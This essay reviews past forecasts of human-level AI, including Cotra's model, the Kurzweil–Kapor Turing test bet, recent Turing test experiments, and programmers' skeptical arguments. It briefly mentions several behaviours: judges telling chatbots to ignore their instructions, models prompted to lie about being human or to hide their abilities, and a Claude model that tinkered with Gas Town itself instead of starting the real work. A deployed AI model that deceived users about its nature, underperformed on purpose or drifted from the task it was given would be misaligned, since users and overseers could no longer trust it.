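Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate because she suspected that a narrow benchmark would overstate progress. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered, than on easy ones like this. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on the other three main parts of her model. Yet her model treated the rate as a single fixed value, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

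John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and the date moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was good and one input was bad. That's plausible, but 2030 is also a forecast. So far, Cotra's date can be compared only with what well-informed people expect now, and they may be wrong too.

Yudkowsky's third unknown also remains. Cotra estimated that 2020's algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's review, objected that these comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, however good the algorithms were by then. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on the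 same blog, reports his objection.

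## The 2002 wager on the Turing test

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He had reached that year by extrapolating the trend in the price of computing. In the test, judges converse by text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, according to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002). It will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

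Most forecasters of the time never explained how to judge whether their predictions had come true. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on a procedure and published their reasoning, which readers can assess separately from the result.

### The rules

Alan Turing left most of the details open. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he started from a parlour game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, and then put a machine in the man's place. He mentioned five minutes of questioning but did not settle how expert the judges should be. The wager's rules, in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), are much more specific:

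- A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name a substitute, and together they choose the third member.
- The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation.
- Each judge interviews the machine and each of the foils by text for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
- The machine and the foils all try to seem human, and all of them may invent a life history.

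The machine must then meet two thresholds. Each judge declares every candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must declare the machine human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three human foils. A machine ranked 2, 3 and 3, for example, has a median of 3 and meets this threshold if at least two of the foils have medians of 3 or lower.

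Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person might fail. If every judge ranked the candidates at random and declared only the lowest-ranked one a machine, the machine would pass 56% of the time. A session consists of at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the machine has to pass, so the committee will have to decide. With three trials, the same machine would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, 59% of passing two or more, and 18% of passing all three.

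It will also have trouble finding people who qualify. Judges and foils must be humans whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through "the use of an external computer". A strict reading excludes anyone who relies on a chatbot at work. Kapor and Kurzweil can change rules that prove unfair or infeasible, and they will probably need to change this one.

### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's reply

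Kapor was a practitioner, but he hardly mentioned the difficulty of writing programs. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he argued mostly from what people are like. They are conscious, they have bodies, they live in constant contact with their surroundings, and their feelings shape what they can think. In his view, a computer has no body, senses, feelings or awareness, so it cannot have human experiences. The judges may ask about anything, including art, childhood and love, and he concluded that a computer could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

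He then asked where the machine would get its knowledge. Kurzweil expected it to learn from scanned books and other printed matter. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that book learning builds on this. He argued that people cannot fully put into words most of what they know, especially about bodies, perception and emotion, so nobody has written it down for a machine to read. He thought a machine that had absorbed a library would be a kind of savant, and that the judges would identify it by the gaps in its knowledge.

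Kapor also doubted Kurzweil's plan to scan the brain and copy its methods. Nobody knew whether thinking was only information processing. Hormones regulate emotion and emotion regulates thought, and scientists understood little of how the brain and the hormonal system interact. People had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and Kapor predicted that the comparison with a computer would also fall out of use. Like other doubters of the time, he cited the collapse of expert systems.

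Kurzweil replied the same day in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002). He accepted the criticism of expert systems and the importance of emotion, and he thought Kapor's best point was that most experience is not book learning. But he argued that machines would also have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people and by watching an enormous amount of human interaction over the web. He expected researchers to work out how emotion operates by studying the brain, and said the hormonal system was far simpler than the nervous system. He also argued that the test measures performance, so a machine would have to reflect on itself convincingly, but whether it was conscious was a separate question.

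Kurzweil, who bet that a machine would pass, thought it would need to surpass human intelligence to do so. It would have to invent a human past and defend it for hours, which is harder than telling the truth even for a person.

### The concession about Jeopardy

Kapor had said in advance that he could imagine a machine winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. He thought both rely on remembering facts.

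In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most famous Jeopardy! champions. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Watson had no internet connection, so it searched a stored collection of reference works and other text. It scored many candidate answers against the evidence and buzzed when its confidence was high enough. It made an error that a human champion would be unlikely to make, answering "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities".

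Kapor had allowed for a win like Watson's, so it does not count against him, and the Toronto answer shows the kind of gap he expected in a machine that had learned from documents. He thought such a machine could not combine things in new ways. That seemed sensible for years after 2011, but it no longer does, because the 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations was new and could not have been recalled from a book.

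### Controlled Turing tests, 2025 and 2026

For decades, machines did badly in front of careful judges. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest with a panel of experts, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). In 2014 the organisers of a London event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Kurzweil would have gained from agreeing, but he wrote in a response quoted by The Daily Dot that a five-minute conversation was short enough to fool naive judges. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of such dubious claims.

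The first strong evidence of a pass came from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge held two five-minute chats at once on a split screen, one with another participant and one with a machine, and then had to pick the human. If judges cannot tell the two apart, they should pick the machine about half the time.

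The machines were language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges could spot a weak machine. They gave some models a few useful facts about the setting and told them only to convince the judge that they were human. They also told others to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

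The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a second experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants from Prolific. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
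| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did, but it lost almost two-thirds of its games without the persona. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

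These results don't clearly show whether more time helps the judges. GPT-5 won less often in 15 minutes than GPT-4.5 had in five, but they are different models. Llama allows a fairer comparison because the model and persona were the same both times. Among Prolific participants, its win rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in 15. A change that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the drop is only weak evidence that longer interviews are harder for the machine.

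### Kapor's premises against the evidence

Kapor expected questions about human experience to expose a machine, but in the five-minute games they were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their face. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few judges used these methods, though, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

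This considerably weakens Kapor's argument from embodiment but does not refute it, because he had in mind a clever judge determined to catch the machine, and most of these judges made small talk.

His argument from tacit knowledge has a flaw that he could have noticed in 2002. The candidates communicate only in text, so knowledge that nobody can put into words gives the human foil no direct advantage. It might still help indirectly. A person asked what goes wrong when two people carry a wet mattress down a spiral staircase can work out an answer from memories of lifting and gripping things, while a machine has to infer it from what others have written. A judge with two hours could ask dozens of such questions, but nobody has yet tested whether they would distinguish the machine from the human.

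The premise looks much better when applied to robots than to conversation. Robots still lag far behind software, and much of what they lack is physical skill that people cannot explain. Kapor was probably right that such knowledge is hard to get from books, but he was wrong that a machine would need much of it to hold a conversation.

The result for emotion was similar. Psychologists use short stories to test whether children can work out what someone else believes or feels. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes how the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such questions to language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, answered 40% correctly, and GPT-4 answered 95%. Many published papers include the classic questions, so part of the improvement may be memory. Still, a machine evidently needs no feelings of its own to answer questions about other people's, and the judges' difficulty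 telling machines from people in live conversation supports this.

Kapor also thought the gaps in a machine's knowledge would reveal that it was a machine, but Jones and Bergen's judges took ignorance as a sign of a human. Their verdicts were unusually accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something that "any AI should know". Some judged ELIZA human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude.

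The dispute over the brain has mattered less than either man expected. The computer metaphor is still in use, so Kapor's prediction that science will abandon it has not come true, though he gave no date. But the builders of language models trained neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on text instead of scanning a brain and copying its regions, as Kurzweil had proposed. Kurzweil came closest to the method that worked when he expected machines to learn from scanned books and other printed matter, the part of his plan that Kapor had said would fail.

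### Why the bet is still open

The wager's test is much harder than anything Jones and Bergen have tried. Their longest games lasted 15 minutes, and the judge divided attention between two chats, exchanging about 22 messages with each witness. At that pace, a two-hour interview would have about 176 messages. The machine would have to keep an invented life consistent throughout three such interviews, each with a different judge. The committee can also choose judges who know how language models fail. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts or pay judges for correct answers, and they list both as future work, along with tests of an hour or more.

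The thresholds for passing also differ. In the experiments, a machine passed if judges did not pick the human significantly more often than chance. In the wager, it has to do well against three people at once, and a few judges decide the result with no statistical test.

Kurzweil has not treated the experiments as a win. In March 2025, shortly before Jones and Bergen released their results, he said in an interview about the bet (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025) that he had expected about five years in which some people would claim that machines were passing and others would not believe it, and that this period had begun. He thought machines still could not quite maintain a consistent personality, but he saw no reason to change his date. The last session is due in 2029. Any committee member may call an earlier one by raising the money for it, though the Long Now Foundation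 does not have to hold more than two.

Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil. By October 2025, 525 people had answered Matthew_Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus, and together they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, on the play-money market Manifold, stood at 60% in mid-2025. In November 2025, two similar markets listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52% and 55%.

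The 85% looks somewhat high next to another forecast from the same site. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus (2022) for when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test was May 2029, which puts the chance of a pass before 2030 at not much more than half. Either the wager's test is considerably easier, or the two groups of forecasters disagreed. All these figures date from 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

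Neither man stated a probability. If Kapor gave the machine a 10% chance of passing, his Brier score will be 0.81 if it passes and 0.01 if it fails. If Kurzweil gave it a 90% chance, his scores will be the reverse.

### Winning the bet for the wrong reason

If the final session takes place in 2029 and all three judges identify the machine, Kapor will win the bet, but whether his argument was right will depend on how they identified it.

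A capable model might fail the test because it admits to being AI. Developers train many commercial models to do so, and Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would fail for this trivial reason. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models", Jones told UC San Diego. Such a failure would not test Kapor's arguments about embodiment and tacit knowledge. It is also fairly easy to avoid, since whoever calls a session can bring a machine prepared to pose as human. A more serious possibility is that no company with a capable model will want to build a convincing impostor, and that Kapor will win because no strong enough machine enters.

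The machine might also be too clever, as Turing foresaw. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Kurzweil likewise said in his 2025 interview that a machine able to do four days of human work in 40 seconds would have to "dumb itself down".

One commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* rejects this as an excuse, arguing that Kapor wrote about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely and so never meant a test of cleverness alone. That is a fair reading of the bet, and a machine that could not hide its abilities would have lost fairly. But it defends Kapor's reasons less convincingly. He predicted that the machine would lack something that only a body and a human life can supply, and a machine that answers too quickly or knows too much has the opposite problem.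 The persona prompt also suggests that much of this problem goes away once somebody tells the machine how to behave. Kapor's argument would gain support if expert judges consistently caught well-prepared machines by asking about physical and emotional life.

Similarly, a machine could pass the test in Kurzweil's wager without having human-level intelligence, even though the rules treat a pass as demonstrating it. Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, did about as well as people in 15-minute tests but was far from able to do most intellectual work. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) says researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago. A two-hour interview would require more memory and reasoning than a short chat, but it still would not show that the machine could do a job. By 2025 Kurzweil was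 treating AGI as a separate and more important milestone. He defined it as the ability to do what an expert in every field can do. He expects it by 2029 too, but the bet does not cover it.

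## What programmers and computer scientists argued from experience, 2000 to 2008

Kapor had built a software company, but his case against Kurzweil was mostly about bodies and feelings. Other people in computing argued from their experience with software. They knew how badly large programs behave and could not see how anyone would write one that thinks.

### Software that breaks before it bends

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who had run one of its first companies, argued at length in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) that software had not improved to match hardware, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science". He accepted the extrapolators' hardware curve and thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But in software he saw, if anything, a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and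 more bloated until they use up whatever the new chips provide.

His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. In 1990 it took about an hour, and in 2000, on a far faster machine, he had to let it run overnight. One reason is that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Another is that components improve at different rates. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, so the connections became the bottleneck. New code also has to fit with old code written for other purposes, and programmers in a hurry leave problems for whoever comes next.

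Lanier called the main problem brittleness. One wrong character can stop an otherwise perfect program. Software "breaks before it bends", he wrote, so it demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics". He repeated the point six years later in *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006), adding that no other information structure people had ever used behaved this way.

Moravec and Kurzweil needed somebody to write the program that would start machines designing better machines, and Lanier saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could write it. He also did not expect such a program to evolve by itself, because researchers had been breeding programs by Darwinian selection for more than a decade, with some impressive isolated results but no improvement to software in general. He predicted that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the next fifty years of software were like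 the last fifty, and that Moore's law would not overcome the problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

He also made two side predictions that are easier to score. He wrote that if Moore's law lasted another twenty or thirty years, maintaining the world's computers would take the efforts of almost everyone alive, creating "a planet of helpdesks". He may have been half joking, but after 26 years nothing like it has happened. He also said that a program would "certainly" win the Loebner contest's big cash prize in the coming years, because people lower themselves to suit stupid software, but no program ever won it. His account of ordinary software has held up much better. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update to one security product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

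Lanier had once made a forecast by extrapolating trends himself. He told an interviewer, Cooper, that in 1983 he had expected virtual reality to start becoming popular around 2010, based on trends in computing power and materials plus the time needed to write the software. Headsets did not reach ordinary buyers in any numbers until about 2016, roughly six years later than he had expected, even though he had allowed time for the software.

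### Two views from 2004

The programmer Steve Yegge made ten predictions in 2004, most of them for the next five to ten years. He then worked at Amazon, where his essays first appeared on an internal blog, according to Ratfactor's *Yegge-Dex*. None of the ten was about human-level AI, but they show how far ahead a working programmer could predict changes in his own field.

The engineer Dan Luu later graded nine of Yegge's ten predictions, leaving out one that was more of a joke. He found that 4.5 of the 9 came true as written, and that between 7 and 8 were right about the direction of change. Yegge expected a new place online where ordinary people would socialise, and thought that whoever built it would get very rich. Facebook started the same year he made the prediction. He put the market for handheld devices at least five years away, and in 2009 most phones were still basic ones. He also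 expected the programming language Lisp to be among the ten most popular by 2010, but neither Lisp nor its descendants have entered the top ten. Luu thought Yegge made most of his mistakes because he underestimated how long a new tool takes to displace an established one.

Yegge thought Luu's grading was too kind. He had predicted that databases built on the XML format would overtake relational ones by 2011. Another flexible kind of database spread instead, and relational databases remained dominant. Luu counted the prediction as a hit, while Yegge gave himself 0.2 for it, according to *Predictions* (2026), a page on Yegge's site that the AI model Claude compiled. A prediction's score can evidently vary widely depending on whether the grader judges the trend or the wording.

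Yegge made his remark about machine learning in another 2004 essay, "The Google at Delphi". He wrote that with enough computing power and data, AI "by some more realistic definition" comes back within reach, and he noted that statistical learning was already in fashion. Luu credits him with foreseeing how much machine learning would matter to Google. ArnoldIT's *Keeping Google AI in Touch with Reality* (2008) reported that Google still had people watching over some of its algorithms, and that its research director, Peter Norvig, was discussing whether learned models are prone to catastrophic failure. By 2016 the company had put its head of machine learning in charge of search, and machine learning was "involved in every query", as Boing Boing (2016) reported. Yegge was right about the direction of change, but he gave no date, so one can't score his timing.

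Luu attributes such successes to deep knowledge of the subject and good information from inside the industry. He recalls that by 2012 several people at Google had independently concluded that the company should bet heavily on deep learning. But Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so Yegge's score is little evidence about programmers in general. A second forecast from 2004 is also evidence against Luu's explanation.

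Craig Silverstein, Google's technology director, had better access to the company's data than Yegge could have had. An interviewer asked him when a computer would be as smart as a reference librarian. He called understanding language the last frontier of AI and said "about 200 to 300 years", probably nearer 300. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted the interview on the blog Language Log and applied a programmers' rule of doubling any estimate and moving it up to the next unit of time. That turned two or three centuries into four to six thousand years. Liberman did not believe that figure either, and doubted that predictions on such a scale made sense.

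Silverstein's standard was that talking to a computer should be like talking to a librarian, and computers met it in about twenty years. By 2026 anyone can ask a chatbot a question in plain language, get a knowledgeable answer and ask follow-up questions. Librarians are still more careful about whether a source exists, but Silverstein's standard was only about the conversation. If he meant that there was an even chance of this happening within 300 years, with the same chance every year, he gave it about a 5% chance of happening by now. His Brier score is 0.90.

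### "The Singularity Is Far"

Scott Aaronson studies computational complexity, which concerns which problems computers can solve efficiently. In 2008 he read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and replied with *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). He agreed that human-level AI breaks no law of physics and that machines that argued for their rights with wit and originality should have them, but he gave five reasons for disagreeing with Kurzweil's date.

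Aaronson's most important argument came from his own field, where the central question is P versus NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. People who work on such questions get used to knowing exactly what would count as a solution but having no idea how to find one. Aaronson had learned to respond by looking for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first. AI, like P versus NP, had many such questions that nobody had answered. He added that before mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, even the greatest of them could say nothing useful about how far away the proofs were. That is true, but it is a reason to be unsure when AI would arrive rather than to expect it late.

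He also thought that the further off a goal is, the more likely we are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal. Two more of his reasons have little to do with timing. Other people were already thinking about the singularity, so he did not have to. He had also become less optimistic because of the Doomsday Argument, according to which our place in history suggests that humanity may not last much longer.

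His last reason was his own experience. At 12 he had tried to write a BASIC program that would pass the Turing test. He finished the user interface and the part that split sentences into words, but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. As a student he programmed Cornell's robot football team, and learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He then worked on machine learning at Berkeley before moving to quantum computing. He had seen exciting progress, and thought it was a mistake to assume that a field must be either failing or about to reach its ultimate goal. He said that if "forced at gunpoint to guess", he would expect human-level AI to take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

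Michael Vassar objected in the comments that people have achieved almost nothing through a slog of millennia. Aaronson then restored a phrase he had cut from his draft, about "the obvious potential for black swans along the way". His guess assumed that no surprise would change the terms of the question, and he called that assumption far from safe.

The caveat makes the guess hard to score, because if Aaronson thought a surprise was quite likely, his guess predicted very little. But in the same discussion he compared discovering a key to AI within a year to receiving a message from extraterrestrials, or to Russia or China taking over the world, which suggests he thought a surprise was unlikely. Without the caveat, "many centuries" implies about a 4% chance of AI by 2026.

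### What not knowing how can tell you

Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He shared Aaronson's distrust of Kurzweil's curves and wrote that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive. But he thought Aaronson was mistaking not knowing how to build AI for knowing that it was far away. AI will feel very hard to someone who doesn't know how to build it, he argued, and will feel much the same whether the solution is five years away or a hundred. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved.

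Aaronson answered that he claimed no such knowledge and was guessing under uncertainty, as anyone who reasons with probabilities must. He also disputed the history. By the 1930s, he wrote, physicists understood quite well that a bomb was feasible if a whole country turned itself into a uranium factory, but they couldn't foresee the war that made one do it. He was less sure about flight and asked his readers for help. The Wrights' experience supports Yudkowsky's argument. Wilbur later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

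If researchers feel lost 95% of the time when an invention is a century away, and 60% of the time when it is ten years away, then feeling lost multiplies the odds in favour of the century by 95/60, or about 1.6. Someone who began with even odds should move to 61% for the century. (These percentages are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.) So Yudkowsky went slightly too far if he meant that ignorance is no evidence at all. But it is weak evidence, and a prediction of "centuries or millennia" needs much more support.

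Aaronson also thought AI was like cancer or climate change, a problem with no single key but "a million little keys" that open doors with more little keys behind them. If that is right, a single discovery can't bring a solution much closer, and slow progress now is a fair basis for predicting slow progress later.

Another commenter, William Newman, used the history of software to argue for the opposite conclusion. He guessed that designing something that learns as well as a baby would be no more complicated than designing Unix or the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, because so few genes lay out a baby's brain. Both of those needed several elegant ideas and a lot of tedious work, and both arrived about a decade after affordable hardware made them possible. He acknowledged exceptions, such as Vladimir Arnold's analysis of the stability of orbits, which came centuries after people had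 a use for it, but he thought they had been rare since the Industrial Revolution. If Moravec was right about the brain, the hardware would arrive by about 2018, and Newman saw no reason to allow more than another decade for the design.

That gives 2028 at the latest, so the forecast can't be scored yet, though it already looks much closer to correct than Aaronson's. Newman and Lanier both argued from common knowledge among programmers about big software projects, Newman from how long they had taken once the hardware was ready and Lanier from how well they worked.

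### What AI has done in Aaronson's own field

For seventeen years nothing in complexity theory gave Aaronson much reason to change his mind. Then in September 2025 he wrote that AI had come for "the most quintessentially human of all human intellectual activities", meaning proving theorems about quantum complexity classes. After several wrong tries, GPT-5 had helped him with a step where he was stuck. He thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025).

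That limit did not last long. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points in the plane, which Aaronson (2026) reported in "Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance". In October OpenAI released 372 results at once. According to Aaronson (2026), the company had tried its model on about 4,000 open problems, for roughly three hours each. One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009.

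In November, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, announced that an AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed a year after his 2008 post. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers can't hugely outperform ordinary ones on most inputs. Two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day that VP and VNP differ, as Aaronson (2026) relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

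Also on that day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) solved a problem taught in first algorithms courses, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Since the 1990s computer scientists had known a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it depended on random choices. The new method makes no random choices. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had checked, simplified and explained them.

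In 2008 Aaronson said that one should work on the easier questions that come before P versus NP. AI has now answered one of the best-known of these. P versus NP itself was not among October's results, which he wrote was "surely not for lack of trying". In the comments on his 2008 post, he also suggested that we might recognise greater-than-human intelligence by its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis "in 1 second or less". Newman objected that this bar was much higher than necessary. AI has since proved the hypothesis, but it took longer than a second.

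One opinion in the 2008 post has held up so far. Aaronson doubted that advanced AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, because any computer above a certain threshold can imitate any other, given enough time. When Moshkovitz first read the Unique Games proof, she wrote that it seemed like the work of someone on psychedelics and called its central construction "alien craziness". Three weeks later, after studying it with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she was explaining it at a whiteboard.

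Proving theorems is not the same as doing nearly all intellectual work, so the forecast of centuries is still unresolved, and its Brier score still looks excellent. But the forecast would be hard to defend now. Aaronson wrote that we should give reasons that are "open to refutation and revision", and the reason he ranked first was that nobody could answer the easier questions.

Gasarch (2026), another complexity theorist, gives more exact dates in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, where he recalls when he expected the Unique Games Conjecture to be proved. In 2006 he thought somebody would prove it by 2011, and in 2016 he thought it would happen by 2026. In January 2026 he expected to wait another ten to twenty years, but by his count it took seven months. His first prediction was fifteen years too early and his last was at least nine years too late, although the problem was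 precisely stated and in his own specialty. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) also describes hearing that AI had shown that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. He assumed it had searched for a bigger example of the kind people already used, but it had found an entirely different approach.

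### Programmers on Slashdot, June 2008

The archives of Slashdot, a technology news site that many programmers read, give some idea of what programmers less prominent than Aaronson and Lanier thought. On 12 June 2008 the site linked to an interview in which Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said he preferred a world in which computers are "still very very stupid". The discussion, *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), drew nearly 400 comments. Those that follow either gave a timeline for AI or argued from how hard it is to program. They are anecdotes, since people chose whether to post, most used pseudonyms, and nobody checked their occupations.

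A user called hawkeye_82 argued that people at our current level of intelligence would never create AI, because they would first have to work out how human thought operates, and if that were simple enough to work out, we would be too simple to do it. Another user, smchris, thought AI was "many hundred years in the future" at the most optimistic. A third, lgw, saw "a total failure to take even the smallest step" towards machine sentience, and pointed out that nobody had yet made software as smart as a hamster. RexDevious asked whether people knew how hard it was to get a machine to show anything "remotely" like intelligence.

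Several people disagreed, and some of their replies look very good now. One said that you give such a machine the ability to acquire intelligence from experience, rather than intelligence itself, and "you don't even need to know how it works!" Another compared this with aeroplanes, which people built without copying birds. A user called zacronos had tried it for a class project, writing a program that evolved its own way of playing the board game Reversi. Zacronos limited the program to looking four moves ahead so that it couldn't win by brute calculation.

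Some optimists shared the pessimists' picture of how AI would come about. One of them, flnca, thought researchers could write a mind "like a normal software application" if they studied the mind instead of the brain, and that the resulting AI might overtake people within minutes.

A Slashdot user called Surt had a similar blind spot in an earlier discussion about Google's future. In February 2006 Surt doubted that the company would last another nine years, because it had no real assets, just "a bunch of computers, some code, and an algorithm" (Slashdot (2006)). Google easily outlasted the forecast. Computers, code and an algorithm, together with the data that passed through them, turned out to be most of what it takes to build a language model.

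### Would programs write programs?

Of these writers, Lanier came closest to making a forecast about automated programming. He said that, if past progress was a guide, computers would not become "virtuoso engineers". He also predicted decades of trouble in biology, where each laboratory designed its software as if everything else would conform to it. Tired researchers would keep transferring data by hand between programs until "some fabled future time" when software could connect the programs on its own.

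That time came within about 25 years. Language models now write programs from a description in plain English and can take on whole software migrations. They can also do work that a single error would ruin. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the longest that any program of n simple instructions can run before it stops. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot determine the value of BB(8000). Lowering that number from 8000 requires writing a smaller program with the right property, and by 2026 people had reached 393. Aaronson reports that Jeffrey Ketchersid used AI coding agents to lower it to 335 in October, and that another AI-assisted effort reached 230 a week later.

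Practitioners kept underestimating this until very late. At the end of 2024 Yegge, by then an enthusiast for coding with AI, wrote that anyone who expected agents to let company bosses launch apps without hiring developers was "smoking some serious crack". Within months he reversed himself, predicting in 2025 that programmers would be running fleets of agents by early 2026, and he built such a system, called Gas Town. *Predictions* lists the first claim as a miss and the second as a provisional hit, since companies still employ developers and the larger gains he promised have not yet appeared.

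Software is still brittle. In August 2026 Yegge wrote that Gas Town had worked brilliantly until he moved it to a newer version of the Claude model, which kept tinkering with Gas Town itself instead of starting on the real work, and he gave up on the system (quoted in Willison 2026). This fits Lanier's view that one changed component can bring down the whole, but he was wrong to believe that software this fragile could not also write software.

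### From "I cannot see how to program it" to "it is far off"

Lanier, Aaronson and the Slashdot pessimists relied on much the same chain of reasoning:

1. Nobody can describe, step by step, how a mind does what it does.
2. To make a machine do something, a person has to write down the steps.
3. People get better at writing large programs only slowly.
4. Therefore a machine that thinks is a long way off.

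The argument failed because its second statement is false. A person can write a program that learns, and let it find the steps. The first statement was true in 2008 and is still true, and the third was a fair summary of fifty years of software.

To build a language model, for example, a programmer specifies a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. The program then compares these probabilities with the word that came next, works out which way a small change to each number would have improved the prediction, and makes all the changes. It repeats this over trillions of words. The training code can be a few thousand lines or fewer, and none of it describes grammar, law or how to fix a bug. The finished model's abilities depend on the numbers, which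 no person wrote or can fully read. Programmers therefore never had to write the subroutine that understands the question, which is where Aaronson got stuck at 12.

Training also lets faster chips make software more capable. A hand-written word processor runs faster on a faster computer but gains no new abilities, while a learned system can use the extra computing to train a larger network on more examples. Under what Gwern calls the scaling hypothesis, abilities that researchers believed would need complicated designs appear in simple networks when these are made very large and trained on enough data. So Lanier was right that hardware had done little for software as he knew it, but wrong to expect this to continue. He had made an exception for unforeseen intellectual achievements, which partly excuses the mistake.

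He had considered a neural network that grows large and fast enough to have a "moment of insight" and rewrite its own operating system. He rejected the idea because, in every example he knew, things that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs adapt to a new drug within years but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. That was a reasonable pattern to notice, but trained networks don't fit it. A few months of training turns a network with random weights into one that translates, writes software and proves theorems.

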